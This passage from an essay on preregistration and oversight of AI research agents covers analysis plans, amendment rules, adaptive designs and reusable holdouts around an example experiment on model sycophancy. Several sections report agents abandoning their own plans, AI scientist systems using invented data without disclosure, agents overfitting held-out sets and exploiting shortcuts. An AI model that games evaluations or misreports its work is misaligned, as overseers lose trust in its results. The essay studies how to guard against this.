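The scoring was strict, since a researcher who names one outcome may reasonably assume that this excludes all others. Researchers also chose which form to use, so the more careful ones may have preferred the detailed form. Still, the detailed form did best where it included a specific question. Only 2% of its plans omitted the criteria for drawing a conclusion, compared with 85% of plans on the other form. A team should therefore ask its agent about each choice separately rather than request "a detailed analysis plan".

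The checklist's 34 choices include how to treat missing data, so a researcher using it would know to write a rule for that. But to write a rule that works, they would also have to know the data, including that the 1996 survey recorded missing incomes as 999,996.

### The right to decide what a contract omits

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

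People leave contracts incomplete for several reasons, and most of them also apply to an experiment's specification. The team may not think of every case, or may decide that covering an unlikely one isn't worth the time. It may care about something it can't describe or check, such as whether a model's disagreement sounds respectful. It may also leave a gap on purpose because it expects to know more later.

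Bakker and colleagues ran into the same problem with their own registered plan, which they had revised until a colleague gave it full marks for specificity. Their scoring rules covered blinding, the practice of hiding from participants or staff who receives which treatment. A plan that never mentioned blinding usually counted as "not applicable". The detailed form included a question about blinding, so many researchers wrote that their study had none, and those answers scored zero. The team followed the rules as registered and reported the scores, but warned that the scores misrepresented the detailed form.

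When a contract omits something, someone still has to decide what to do. ProMarket, an economics publication, explains that Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman called this authority the residual right of control, the right to decide how to use an asset in every situation the contract doesn't cover, and equated it with ownership. Hart argues in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that these rights have an optimal allocation. Sometimes it is more efficient for one owner to hold them all, and sometimes for several owners to share them.

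The sycophancy team owns the computers and can stop the agent, so it formally holds the residual right to decide whatever the specification leaves open. In practice the agent makes these decisions, because it writes the code and rarely has to ask. The team could let the agent settle technical matters and keep for itself any decision that might affect the verdict. But the two are hard to separate in advance, since the treatment of an income code looks like a technical matter but could affect the verdict.

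The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged this theory. They showed that, in principle, people who can't describe future events may still be able to write a contract that works as well as a complete one, if they can foresee what the possible outcomes would be worth to them. This is a serious objection to the claim that indescribable events alone make contracts incomplete, and according to VoxEU, it led Hart to change his research agenda. Their argument helps the sycophancy team very little, because people who overlook a choice can't foresee how much it will matter to them.

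Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield identify a more practical difference between people and AI, which is that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms. A supplier of peas knows without being told that they should be edible, and a court would agree. The two authors propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps with such terms. Current language models have absorbed many of these norms from text, but Claude Code's unusual choice of main model suggests that they don't always follow a particular field's conventions.

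### Letting a better-informed analyst commit first

The team may have a good reason to leave some choices to the agent. By the end of development, the agent may have more information about the experiment than the team does, such as how much the scores vary and which training runs tend to fail. Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, work out how a decision-maker, such as a drug regulator, can benefit from the knowledge of an analyst, such as a drug company, without letting the analyst pick favourable results.

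Their model has four steps:

1. The decision-maker announces a rule for turning reports into decisions.
2. The analyst, who has private knowledge but hasn't seen the data, sends a message, such as a pre-analysis plan.
3. The analyst sees whatever results are available and chooses which ones to report.
4. The decision-maker applies the rule to the message and the reported results.

The analyst always wants the same decision, such as approval of a drug. The analyst can hide results but can't falsify them, and the decision-maker can't tell whether a missing result was unfavourable or never existed.

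Kasy and Spiess illustrate this with an experiment at two sites. Each site that succeeds in running the experiment produces an independent estimate of the same effect, with a standard error of 1. The first site succeeds 90% of the time and the second 50%, and the analyst knows in advance which sites will succeed. The decision-maker wants to test at the 5% level whether the effect is above zero. The table shows how four rules perform.

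| Decision-maker's rule | False positives when both sites have results | Chance of detecting a true effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test whatever the analyst reports | 11% | 73% |
| Require results from both sites | 5% | 40% |
| Use only the first site | 5% | 57% |
| Have the analyst name the sites in advance, then require all of their results | 5% | 72% |

Naming the sites in advance removes the extra false positives and reduces power very little. A message naming them after the analyst had seen the data would be worthless, because the analyst could name only the site with the better result.

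Kasy and Spiess show that the decision-maker should let the analyst choose any test that would be valid if every result were available, and then assume the worst about unreported results. The analyst then gains nothing by hiding a result and has good reason to choose the test most likely to detect a real effect. A preregistered plan is useful only because the decision-maker and the analyst want different things. Someone who analyses data purely for their own use doesn't need a plan, because they have no reason to cheat.

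The sycophancy team could apply this by letting the agent choose, before the final runs, between the two ways of calculating the interval. The agent may know from development how strongly scores with the same seed correlate. If the agent then failed to provide a planned score, the script would count the missing score against the new method.

An AI agent fits the model in that it has private knowledge, and its prompt or training may favour a positive result. But the team can log everything the agent does, so the agent can't easily hide a result. With a complete log, the team could demand every result. The model assumes a fixed list of possible results, whereas an agent can invent new analyses after seeing the data. It also assumes that the analyst never reports anything false, but the AI scientist systems that Luo and colleagues tested sometimes used invented data without disclosing it.

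The model also concerns only how to test a hypothesis efficiently, so the limit on lost capability remains the team's to set.

### Plans written as code

A team can settle many small choices by writing the analysis as code before the final runs. In 2021 Daniel Lakens and Lisa DeBruine proposed that researchers specify their hypothesis tests in a form a computer can evaluate, including which results would count for or against the hypothesis. A script that calculates an interval has to use a particular method, so the team can't leave that choice open by accident.

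Code can settle many decisions that a written specification leaves open, as the rise in exact reproduction from about 1% to 100% shows. But Brady and Finnigan wrote their code for data they already had, so it handled the oddities in that data. A script written before the data exist may crash or, worse, continue with a meaningless number.

To find such problems, the team can rehearse the analysis on invented scores for which it knows the right verdict.

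| Invented result | Correct verdict | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-point reduction, capability unchanged | Supported | The script subtracts in the wrong direction |
| No difference | Not supported | The script calls every non-significant result "inconclusive" |
| Abandoned answers fall from 30% to 15%, but refusals rise from 0% to 20% | Not supported | The script leaves out refusals |
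| Eight-point reduction, with correlated pairs | Depends on the interval | The team never chose how to calculate it |
| One of the 16 scores is missing | Inconclusive | The script averages the remaining scores |

A rehearsal exposes only the problems that someone thought to include in the made-up data, and nobody would have thought to include an income of 999,996. The team should therefore also run the script on real data from the development stage. If the agent first shuffles the labels of the two methods, the run will still expose missing values and strange codes, but it won't show which method is better.

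Code is precise, but many people find it harder to read than prose. A team member may approve a script without noticing a line that mistakenly drops refusals, and the script will then repeat the mistake every time it runs. The team still needs a written plan of what the code should do to check the code against.

### Default rules for unlisted choices

Some choices will remain open even after a rehearsal. The specification can include default rules for them, much as the law supplies terms that a contract omits:

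- Follow a named reference program wherever it settles the matter.
- Treat both methods in the same way.
- If several options remain, use the one least favourable to the new method.
- Stop and ask a named person if the options lead to different verdicts in a rehearsal.
- Record every unlisted choice and its alternatives in the report.

These rules have different weaknesses. A reference program would have settled the four choices in the 2014 study, but a new experiment may not have one. Equal treatment isn't always neutral, because a script that skips unreadable replies from both models favours the model that produces more of them. Choosing the least favourable option follows the same logic as the worst-case assumption in Kasy and Spiess's model. It protects against false claims but makes the team more likely to miss a real improvement. In the example of the two intervals, it would make the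 result "inconclusive", even though analysing the pairs uses the data better.

Asking a person leaves the decision with the team, but the agent can only ask about choices it notices. An agent that sorts education codes into three levels may see only one way to do it, so the team can't rely on the agent to list every choice the plan left open. The team could have a second agent write the analysis independently from the same plan, then investigate any difference between the two agents' results on rehearsal data. Agreement would be weaker evidence if both agents ran on the same model.

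### Signing a plan that an agent drafted

If an agent drafts the plan, the script and the rehearsal data, a person only has to sign off. The value of that approval depends partly on whether the agent chose evidence that could answer the question.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that open-ended research requires skills such as deciding what evidence would settle a question. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. One was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for language-model use and extra money for computing.

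Both agents failed largely because of the evidence they chose, though the experiment didn't measure that choice separately. Their initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents rejected them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. In the second project, the agent tried six signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The agents' papers received a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

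The agents also departed from their own plans. In the project on personality, the agent scheduled 42 hours of exploration to cover three methods but stopped after five hours. The instructions required at least 48 hours to pass before writing began, unless another AI approved an earlier start, and that AI approved one at the first request. Both agents also exceeded the limits on paper length.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented data to make their conclusions more attractive. The agents tended to replace ambitious claims with negative results, the opposite of what the analyst in Kasy and Spiess's model would do. A rule that assumes the worst about missing results does not stop an agent from giving up on a good hypothesis too early.

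In a repeat of the second project, GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses, which kept its report of a negative result honest. It also found a real dataset to work with, but registration couldn't make up for experiments that were still too small to support a conclusion.

The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Newer models may choose better evidence. Planning a narrow comparison, such as the sycophancy experiment, is also easier than answering an open question.

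AI reviewers can help the person who signs. In both projects, they raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including the one to the six signals. But they listed serious flaws among minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Someone still had to judge which objections were serious enough to change the experiment.

The signer also needs time to read the plan. In a pilot for the study by Bakker and colleagues, scoring one plan took two hours on average. In the study itself, two coders who read the same plan gave the same score 75% of the time, but agreed on the number of hypotheses in only 14% of cases. Two people could therefore sign the same document and believe they had approved different tests.

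A signature shows at least who accepts responsibility for the experiment, but it shows that a person made the decisive choices only if the signer knew the alternatives. The agent's draft could list the main options it rejected and the verdict each would produce on the rehearsal data. The signer could also predict the verdicts for five invented results before seeing the script's answers. Someone guessing at random among the three verdicts would have a 1 in 243 chance of getting all five right, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the signer understood the verdict rule. The signer would still have to read the conversations to judge whether the test measures sycophancy.

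The signature also can't cover choices that nobody listed, so the specification needs a field for who will make them. The sycophancy team could let the agent change the analysis code as long as every rehearsal still gives exactly the same numbers. A named team member would decide everything else that affects the data, the training or the scores.

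## Changing the plan after the work has begun

A specification can also be wrong about a choice it does cover. Eight runs may turn out to be too few, the test conversations too easy, or the scoring model unable to read a common kind of reply. The team needs some way to change the plan, or the agent may spend 96 GPU-hours on a test the team already knows is faulty. But the plan no longer protects the result if anyone can change it at any time, because they could adjust the test to get the result they want.

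### What a fixed workflow costs a search

While developing their research agents, Wen and colleagues found that versions with a fixed workflow did worse than versions without one. The fixed workflow was to propose ideas, write plans, write the code, run a quick test, train in full, analyse the results and repeat. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following this workflow went through planning and into full training anyway. Agents without a prescribed workflow tested the assumption in a cheap experiment first, and trained in full only if it held.

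Fixing the ideas in advance also hurt performance. The researchers had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas before the work began, and agents that used the pool did much worse than agents that received only loose directions. Too many of the ideas were alike, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. An agent free to choose would have dropped those as soon as early results were poor.

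Wen and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They saw the same patterns across many development runs but did not validate them at full scale, and they give no figures. Agents did not always do better with less guidance. In a larger comparison, nine agents that each received a different loose direction improved faster and reached a higher final score than nine that received none. The agents without directions soon settled on a few similar approaches.

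The findings also concern how to search for a method rather than how to test one, since all of these agents worked towards a score whose definition they couldn't change. The sycophancy specification separates the two in the same way. The agent can develop the new method however it likes within its 20 trials, and the lock applies to the comparison that follows. The findings are a good reason to let the agent choose its own steps during development, but not to unlock the metric.

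### The economists' case against exhaustive plans

Economists have objected to detailed plans for tests as well. Benjamin Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, points out that an economics paper often asks a chain of questions, each of which depends on the answer to the one before, so a complete plan has to cover every branch. If each question has three possible answers, a chain of four questions needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 planned analyses, most of which nobody will run. Olken feared that researchers who had to specify everything would write simpler, less nuanced papers.

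In *Pre-Analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible* (2015), Lucas Coffman and Muriel Niederle prefer replicating experiments to relying on pre-analysis plans. They calculate that three to five replications would correct even very inaccurate beliefs, including when some replicators are modestly biased.

*In Praise of Moderation* (Banerjee et al., 2020) argues that the short form in the American Economic Association's trial registry usually provides the main benefits of a pre-analysis plan. Banerjee and his coauthors would ask for more detail if subgroups matter or if someone involved has a vested interest in the result. They worry that, if readers discount everything outside the plan, researchers will not run some field experiments and will leave interesting observations unreported. They suggest publishing the results of the planned analyses in a short separate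 report and judging the research paper on its own merits.

However, Brodeur and colleagues found less p-hacking only where economists had written a complete analysis plan, which is a reason not to rely on the short form. Banerjee and colleagues would also make an exception for cases of vested interest, and an agent whose prompt reveals the hoped-for result comes close to that.

Replication is a stronger alternative when an agent can repeat an analysis in minutes. But repeating the sycophancy experiment would take another 96 GPU-hours, and a replication that used the same faulty metric would reproduce the fault.

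Olken's objection still applies to agents, because a person has to approve what they write. An agent can write all 40 analyses in a few minutes, but a person who spends ten minutes reviewing each one needs nearly seven hours. It is more practical to plan the first question in full and write the next plan after seeing the first result.

### How clinical trials allow amendments

Clinical trials can last for years, so medicine has detailed rules for changing a plan. Under the international guideline on good clinical practice, investigators normally need an ethics committee's approval before they implement a change to the protocol. They can act without prior approval to remove an immediate hazard to a patient or to make administrative changes, such as a new telephone number.

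Approval alone doesn't keep the statistics valid, because a committee could approve a change that someone proposed after seeing which treatment was ahead. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, a 1998 guideline known as ICH E9, therefore says that sponsors should decide on any change to the entry criteria without knowing which patients received which treatment. The amendment must also cover any consequences for the sample size and the analysis.

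A trial can change even its primary outcome in this way. Investigators testing remdesivir against Covid-19 in early 2020 had planned to compare patients' condition on day 15. Evidence from outside the trial then suggested that the illness often lasted longer than doctors had expected. Statisticians who didn't know the treatment assignments and had seen no outcome data proposed measuring time to recovery instead. The investigators finalised the amendment before any interim results were available. They kept the original measure as the key secondary outcome and published both results in *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* (Beigel et al., 2020). Readers could therefore check whether the switch had created the finding, and both measures favoured the drug.

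### Changes written in advance

In an adaptive design, the protocol states before the trial begins which features may change and how the interim data will determine the change. The main international guideline on such designs, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is a draft that the FDA, the US drug regulator, published for the International Council for Harmonisation. It covers only planned changes. It does not cover an amendment that a monitoring committee proposes after unexpected interim results, or a change based entirely on information from outside the trial, such as the one in the remdesivir trial.

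The council released the draft for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA issued it that September, labeled "Not for implementation". Drug companies and European industry groups praised it overall. However, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports their objection that sponsors seemed to need more justification for an adaptive design than for a fixed one. E20 was still a draft after the council's meeting in June 2026. The only guideline finalized there was an annex on good clinical practice, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic (2026).

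Sample size is a common feature to adapt. Suppose the sycophancy team can afford up to 32 runs per method but has little idea how large the true reduction is. It trains eight models per method, and someone outside the project looks at the estimated reduction and applies a registered rule:

- Below 5 points, stop.
- From 5 to 9 points, train 24 more models per method.
- Above 9 points, train 8 more per method.

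Each stage gives a standardised result, Z = (estimate − 5) / standard error, because the method has to beat five points. If the standard deviation between runs is four points, and the team treats that figure as known, the standard error is 2 points with eight runs per method and 1.15 with 24. At the end, the script combines the two stages:

Z = (Z₁ + Z₂) / √2

The method passes the sycophancy test if Z is above 1.645. The two stages count equally, even if the second has three times as many runs. This keeps the test valid, although it looks wasteful. If the true reduction is exactly five points, Z₂ follows the same normal distribution however many runs the second stage has, so the chance of passing stays at or below 5%.

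Suppose the first stage gives an estimate of 8 points, so Z₁ = 1.5, and the rule adds 24 runs per method. The added runs give an estimate of 6.5 points, so Z₂ = 1.5/1.15 = 1.30. The combined Z is 1.98 and the method passes. The matching 90% interval is 5.3 to 8.8 points, entirely above five. If the rule had added only eight runs and they had given the same 6.5-point estimate, Z₂ would have been 0.75 and the combined Z 1.59, just short of the limit.

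An agent that pooled all the runs and applied the ordinary test could raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to 11.5% if it could choose any number of extra runs, including none, after seeing the first eight. The FDA draft also warns that the chance of error can more than double if the analysis ignores this kind of adaptation.

The table compares the adaptive design with two fixed ones, leaving aside the test of capability.

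| True reduction | Chance of passing, 8 runs per method | Chance of passing, 25 runs per method | Chance of passing, adaptive | Average runs per method, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 10 |
| 5 points | 5% | 5% | 4.9% | 20 |
| 8 points | 44% | 84% | 85% | 25 |
| 12 points | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | 17 |

If the team knew that the true reduction was eight points, it would gain almost nothing by adapting, since a fixed design with 25 runs does about as well. Adapting helps when the team might be wrong about the reduction. It saves 15 runs per method if the new method is nearly useless, and eight if it is very good. With two methods and six GPU-hours per run, those savings come to 180 and 96 GPU-hours.

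The draft generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if people depart from the planned rule for a good reason. For example, researchers may plan to continue a trial with whichever of two doses works better, then find that both work equally well but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. The combined test above allows similar judgement about the number of runs. If computers are scarce, a person can add 16 runs instead of 24 without raising the error rate, provided nobody has seen any second-stage results. The draft says the protocol should state when a method is valid only if everyone follows the rule exactly.

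The size of a change can reveal information about the estimate that prompted it. An agent that learns it must train 24 more models can work out that the estimate was between 5 and 9. If the rule gave a different number of runs for every estimate, the agent could calculate the estimate exactly. The draft therefore suggests having only a few possible sample sizes, and telling trial sites that the target hasn't been reached instead of giving them the new total. The team can likewise keep the new total from the agent by releasing one seed at a time.

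It is safer to change the number of runs based only on how noisy the results are. The team planned eight runs per method, assuming a standard deviation of four points. If it is actually six, the team needs about 18 runs per method. The team can measure the noise by repeating only the usual training, which reveals nothing about the new method, although the new method's noise may differ.

The draft also advises sponsors to limit the number and complexity of adaptations in a confirmatory trial, and not to use them in place of earlier exploratory work. An agent could easily write a plan with 30 adaptations, but the team would struggle to calculate the plan's error rate or to say afterwards which experiment the agent had run.

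### If-then rules after a pilot

Vaccaro adapts the idea to experiments on AI models through staged registration, in which researchers register an initial design and rules for what they will do after a pilot. In one example, if the model answers fewer than 20% of the pilot questions correctly, the researchers add 500 tokens of context. If it answers more than 90% correctly, they switch to harder questions from a backup set. Either extreme would leave little room to see an effect, and because the researchers choose the remedy before the pilot, they can't pick a convenient one afterward.

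The sycophancy experiment needs an if-then rule written in advance. If a model with the usual training abandons only 4% of its correct answers, no method can reduce that by five points. The team could register that it will switch to the backup set, which has more insistent objections, if the rate after the usual training is below 15% on the development conversations. This rule depends only on the baseline. A rule that switched conversations whenever the new method showed no advantage would select conversations that favour the new method, even if the team registered it in advance.

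The rule also has to include the size of the pilot. With 20 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 25% has a 23% chance of scoring below 20%, so the researchers would often fix a problem that didn't exist. With 200 questions, the chance is about 4%. Vaccaro's example also doesn't cover what happens if accuracy is still below 20% after the extra context. An agent might keep adding 500 tokens indefinitely, so the team should allow one adjustment and then require a person to decide.

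If-then rules work only for problems that someone foresaw, and a number triggers them whatever its cause. Wen and colleagues similarly point out that an automated search that picks ideas by score alone may abandon a good one because training became unstable, whereas an agent that reads the training logs can find and repair the fault. A low pilot score could likewise come from a script that cuts off the end of each question, in which case adding context would make the problem worse. The agent should look for such faults before it applies the rule.

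### Which changes need a person

Vaccaro accepts deviations that researchers disclose and justify, because strict adherence sometimes forces them to report an analysis they know is poor. Disclosure after the fact suits a human researcher who makes a few changes a year, but an agent may make dozens in a day, and a long list of changes at the end of a report is hard to judge.

The team can sort changes in advance by whether they could alter the verdict and whether anyone foresaw them.

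| Who decides | Changes in the sycophancy experiment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, which logs the change | Fixing a crash in the analysis code, saving files more often, moving a job to an identical machine | Every rehearsal on invented scores still gives exactly the same numbers |
| A rule in the specification | Repeating a run after a confirmed hardware failure, switching to the backup conversations, adding runs because of noise | The condition in the rule is met, and a script outside the agent's control applies it |
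| A named person | Any change to the metric, the scoring prompt, the test data, the baselines, the exclusions or the limits in the verdict rule | The person hasn't seen test scores for either method |

Any change that doesn't clearly belong in the first two rows goes to a person. The agent shouldn't classify changes alone, since it may label a change to the exclusions as a bug fix. The scoring machine already rejects code whose hash has changed, so it can run the rehearsals itself and refer any change in the numbers to the team.

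The agent can stop a run without permission, just as an investigator can act without permission to remove an immediate hazard. If it notices that test conversations have leaked into the training data, it should stop at once and report the leak. It then needs approval to restart, because otherwise it could use this power to discard runs that were going badly.

The person who approves a change also needs to understand how it affects the claim. A systems engineer can confirm a hardware failure, but whoever set the five-point threshold should decide whether a refusal still counts as an abandoned answer. If that person has seen the scores, a colleague who hasn't should decide instead. If everyone has seen the scores, the team can still change the plan, but it needs to run a new experiment under the revised version.

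### How many approvals a person can handle

In the main study by Wen and colleagues, nine agents worked a combined 800 hours in five days, and a training run took less than two hours. If each agent made one change affecting the specification every two hours, there would be 400 changes to review. A person who needed ten minutes to judge each change and worked eight hours a day would take more than eight days to review them all.

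Agents work through the night, so two-thirds of the requests arrive when nobody is there and wait eight hours on average. Even if the person answers daytime requests immediately, the average wait across all requests is 5.3 hours.

| Share of changes that need a person | Requests in five days | Reading time per day | Agent-hours lost if agents wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 13 hours 20 minutes | 2,133 |
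| One in five | 80 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 427 |
| One in twenty | 20 | 40 minutes | 107 |

If every change needed approval, the agents would spend more time waiting than they spent working in the actual study, and a person facing 80 requests a day would probably start approving them without reading them. If only one change in twenty needs approval, the reading is manageable, and the agents can recover much of the waiting time by working on something else.

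The rate of one change every two hours is a guess and probably too high for a test. The agents in that study were searching for methods and mostly changed the method itself, which wouldn't need approval under the sycophancy specification. In the 16 final runs of the sycophancy experiment, a person might receive two or three approval requests. A team that gets dozens during a confirmatory test has probably locked the plan too early and should return to development.

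### A broken metric, found halfway

The sycophancy specification requires people to label 500 replies per method as a check on the scoring model. Suppose they start while training is under way, without knowing which method produced which reply. After five of the eight pairs have finished, one labeler notices that the scoring model wrongly counts an answer as abandoned when the reply opens politely, as in "You're right to question that, but the answer is still Canberra".

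The new method makes models more polite, which nobody on the team knows yet. Out of 1,000 conversations, the model with the usual training abandons 300 answers, and the scoring model counts 320. The model trained with the new method abandons 200, and the scoring model counts 290. The faulty metric therefore shows a reduction of three percentage points, when the true reduction is ten.

The team could carry on and let the existing rule deal with it. The scoring error is two points for one method and nine for the other. That difference is larger than the three points the specification allows, so the verdict would be "inconclusive". This would be honest, but it would waste all 16 runs because of a fault that someone can fix in an afternoon. An amendment can save them:

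1. The agent stops submitting models but goes on training, since the training doesn't depend on the scores.
2. The person who found the fault describes it, with examples, and records who has seen which data.
3. Someone who has seen no test scores approves a new scoring prompt. The team first checks it against human labels on the development conversations, separately for each method. It looks for errors in both directions, including surrenders that the scoring model missed.
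4. The team publishes the hash of the amended specification, with the date and the reason, before the scoring service releases any scores.
5. The service rescores the stored replies from the five finished pairs and uses the same prompt for the other three.
6. The report gives the results under both versions of the metric.

The fifth step prevents the team from mixing two metrics, which would make the result depend on when they noticed the fault. The third step checks for errors in both directions because a team that looks only for answers wrongly counted as abandoned will tend to lower the abandonment rate for whichever method produces more of those replies.

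With eight runs per method, the 90% interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. The interval is −0.5 to 6.5 points under the old metric, which is inconclusive, and 6.5 to 13.5 under the new one, which supports the claim if capability has held up. An amendment that turns a failure into a success will attract suspicion, and the team can answer it with the dated hash and the scoring service's record that nobody had seen the scores. The people labelling replies might still guess the method from how polite the replies are, which is another reason for someone else to approve the repair.

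The same fault calls for a different response if the team has already seen the scores. Suppose the service had shown a disappointing three-point reduction after five pairs, and the agent had then gone through the replies and found the polite ones. The fault would still be real, but the agent might never have looked if the reduction had been ten points, and a fault that favoured the new method would have gone unnoticed. The original verdict of "inconclusive" therefore stands, and the report explains why. The team can publish the corrected figure as exploratory, then repair the metric and run a new experiment with new seeds and new test conversations.

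## Exploring freely and confirming on unseen data or models

The repaired sycophancy experiment is a fair test because it uses new conversations, and the agent can't have fitted its method to conversations it has never seen. For the same reason, the team can use a much looser specification that lets the agent search freely and locks only the final test.

### One held-out set, used once

In the simplest design, the team splits the data at random. The agent explores the first part, y₁, freely and then commits to one analysis, which a script runs once on the second part, y₂. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the test is T(y₂; φ(y₁)). Because the choice of analysis, φ, depends only on y₁, the p-value from y₂ keeps its usual meaning however many analyses the agent tried on y₁.

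The sycophancy specification already works roughly like this, with 300 conversations for development and 1,000 for the test. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark from their agents.

The final test is smaller because it uses only the data set aside for it. If the team sets aside half of a dataset, the standard error is √2 times what the full dataset would give. An effect that a test on the full dataset would detect 80% of the time then has only about a 51% chance of reaching significance.

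The split also has to separate units that are independent. In the survey data on immigration and social policy, a country's share of immigrants is the same for everyone who lives there. If the team divided the respondents at random, both halves would contain the same countries, and a chance pattern among the countries would appear in both, so the team would have to set aside whole countries instead.

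### What goes wrong when the agent tests twice

An agent that sees the held-out result and tries again has begun to fit its work to the held-out data. Suppose a scoring service holds the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the agent submits 100 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 54%. The agent can do much better by reversing the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then answering each question by majority vote among the 100 sets. This submission scores about 60%, and with 500 sets it would score about 71%, but on new questions it would still get 50%.

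Correcting for 101 tests would not catch this, because the last submission depends on all the earlier ones and its score of 60% is more than six standard deviations above chance.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe an algorithm that lets an analyst consult held-out data many times. It is called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to the training data but can reach the held-out data only through the algorithm. Each query asks for an average, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. The algorithm then follows these steps:

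1. Calculate the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, return the training average.
3. If they differ by more, return the held-out average with some random noise added, and subtract one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't find out exactly where it lies.

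Suppose a model scores 82% on the training data and 81.6% on the held-out data. The agent gets back 82%, which it already knew, so it learns only that the score holds up. If another version scores 88% on the training data and 81% on the held-out data, the agent gets back about 80.7% and the budget shrinks. The budget shrinks only for queries on which the agent has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted quirks of the training data.

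The proof relies on differential privacy, a technique developed to protect people whose records are in a database. With enough noise, replacing any single held-out item barely changes the probability of each answer. The agent therefore learns almost nothing about individual items and can't tailor a method to their quirks, however cleverly it chooses its queries.

The guarantee requires a large held-out set. Let B be the budget, σ the scale of the noise, τ the largest acceptable gap between the held-out average and the true one, and β the acceptable chance that a given query exceeds that gap. It is enough to have

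n ≥ max{2B/(στ), ln(6/β)/τ²}

held-out items. With a budget of ten, noise of one point, a gap of five points and β = 5%, n is 40,000. The sycophancy team's 1,000 conversations wouldn't support even a budget of one, which takes 4,000. The bound covers the worst case, and an ordinary agent may overfit far less than it allows. Still, a team with a small test set should use it once.

With a large enough set, the number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that overfit grows no faster than about n². General-purpose methods, which must answer every query accurately, can't match this. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can answer more than about n² queries from an adversary who knows the true distribution.

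Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers. After k answers, there are at most 2^k possible histories, and each leads the agent to one next analysis. If any single analysis has a chance β of misleading the team, the chance that the agent's next analysis does so is at most 2^k × β. This bound becomes useful when nearly all the answers are the same. With 100 questions and at most two answers of "no", there are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 possible histories, so a final test at level 0.05/5,051, or about 0.00001, is still valid. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), a related paper by the same group, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt used this kind of argument to keep machine learning competition leaderboards accurate.

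None of this protects against shortcuts present in both parts of the data. The agents in the study by Wen and colleagues exploited regularities that also held in the test questions, so a reusable holdout would have confirmed their scores.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Many experiments use a language model to produce or label the data. Researchers can run a released model as often as they like before they register anything, so they could already have seen any result it gives. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose holding out the model instead of data. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

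The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It names the model families and can set conditions such as a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score or a maximum share of unusable replies. It also has to cover what happens if a company launches a new family.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no true effect. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Public chatbots didn't exist yet, so the correct share of AI reviews is presumably zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had received any treatment, but a dishonest researcher might want the second day to come out lower, as if a treatment between the two days had worked.

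The researchers ran 20 models from four companies with 11 configurations, which varied the prompt's wording, the examples in it, the number of items per request and the randomness settings. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model using it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI, or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

Let H(m, c) be 1 if configuration c hacks model m and 0 if it doesn't, and let next(m, c) be the next released model that gives usable answers with c. The mitigation rate is the share of hacks that fail on the next model:

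mitigation rate = #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0} / #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and next(m, c) exists}

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Usable combinations of model and configuration | 197 | 184 |
| Hacks | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 | 32 |
| Mitigation rate | 73.9% | 72.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

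The researchers also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had hacked GPT 5.4, the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. The registration's list of pilot models omitted GPT 5.4, but this doesn't matter much, since five configurations had hacked the last model on the list, GPT 5.3 Chat, and all five failed on Grok 4.20.

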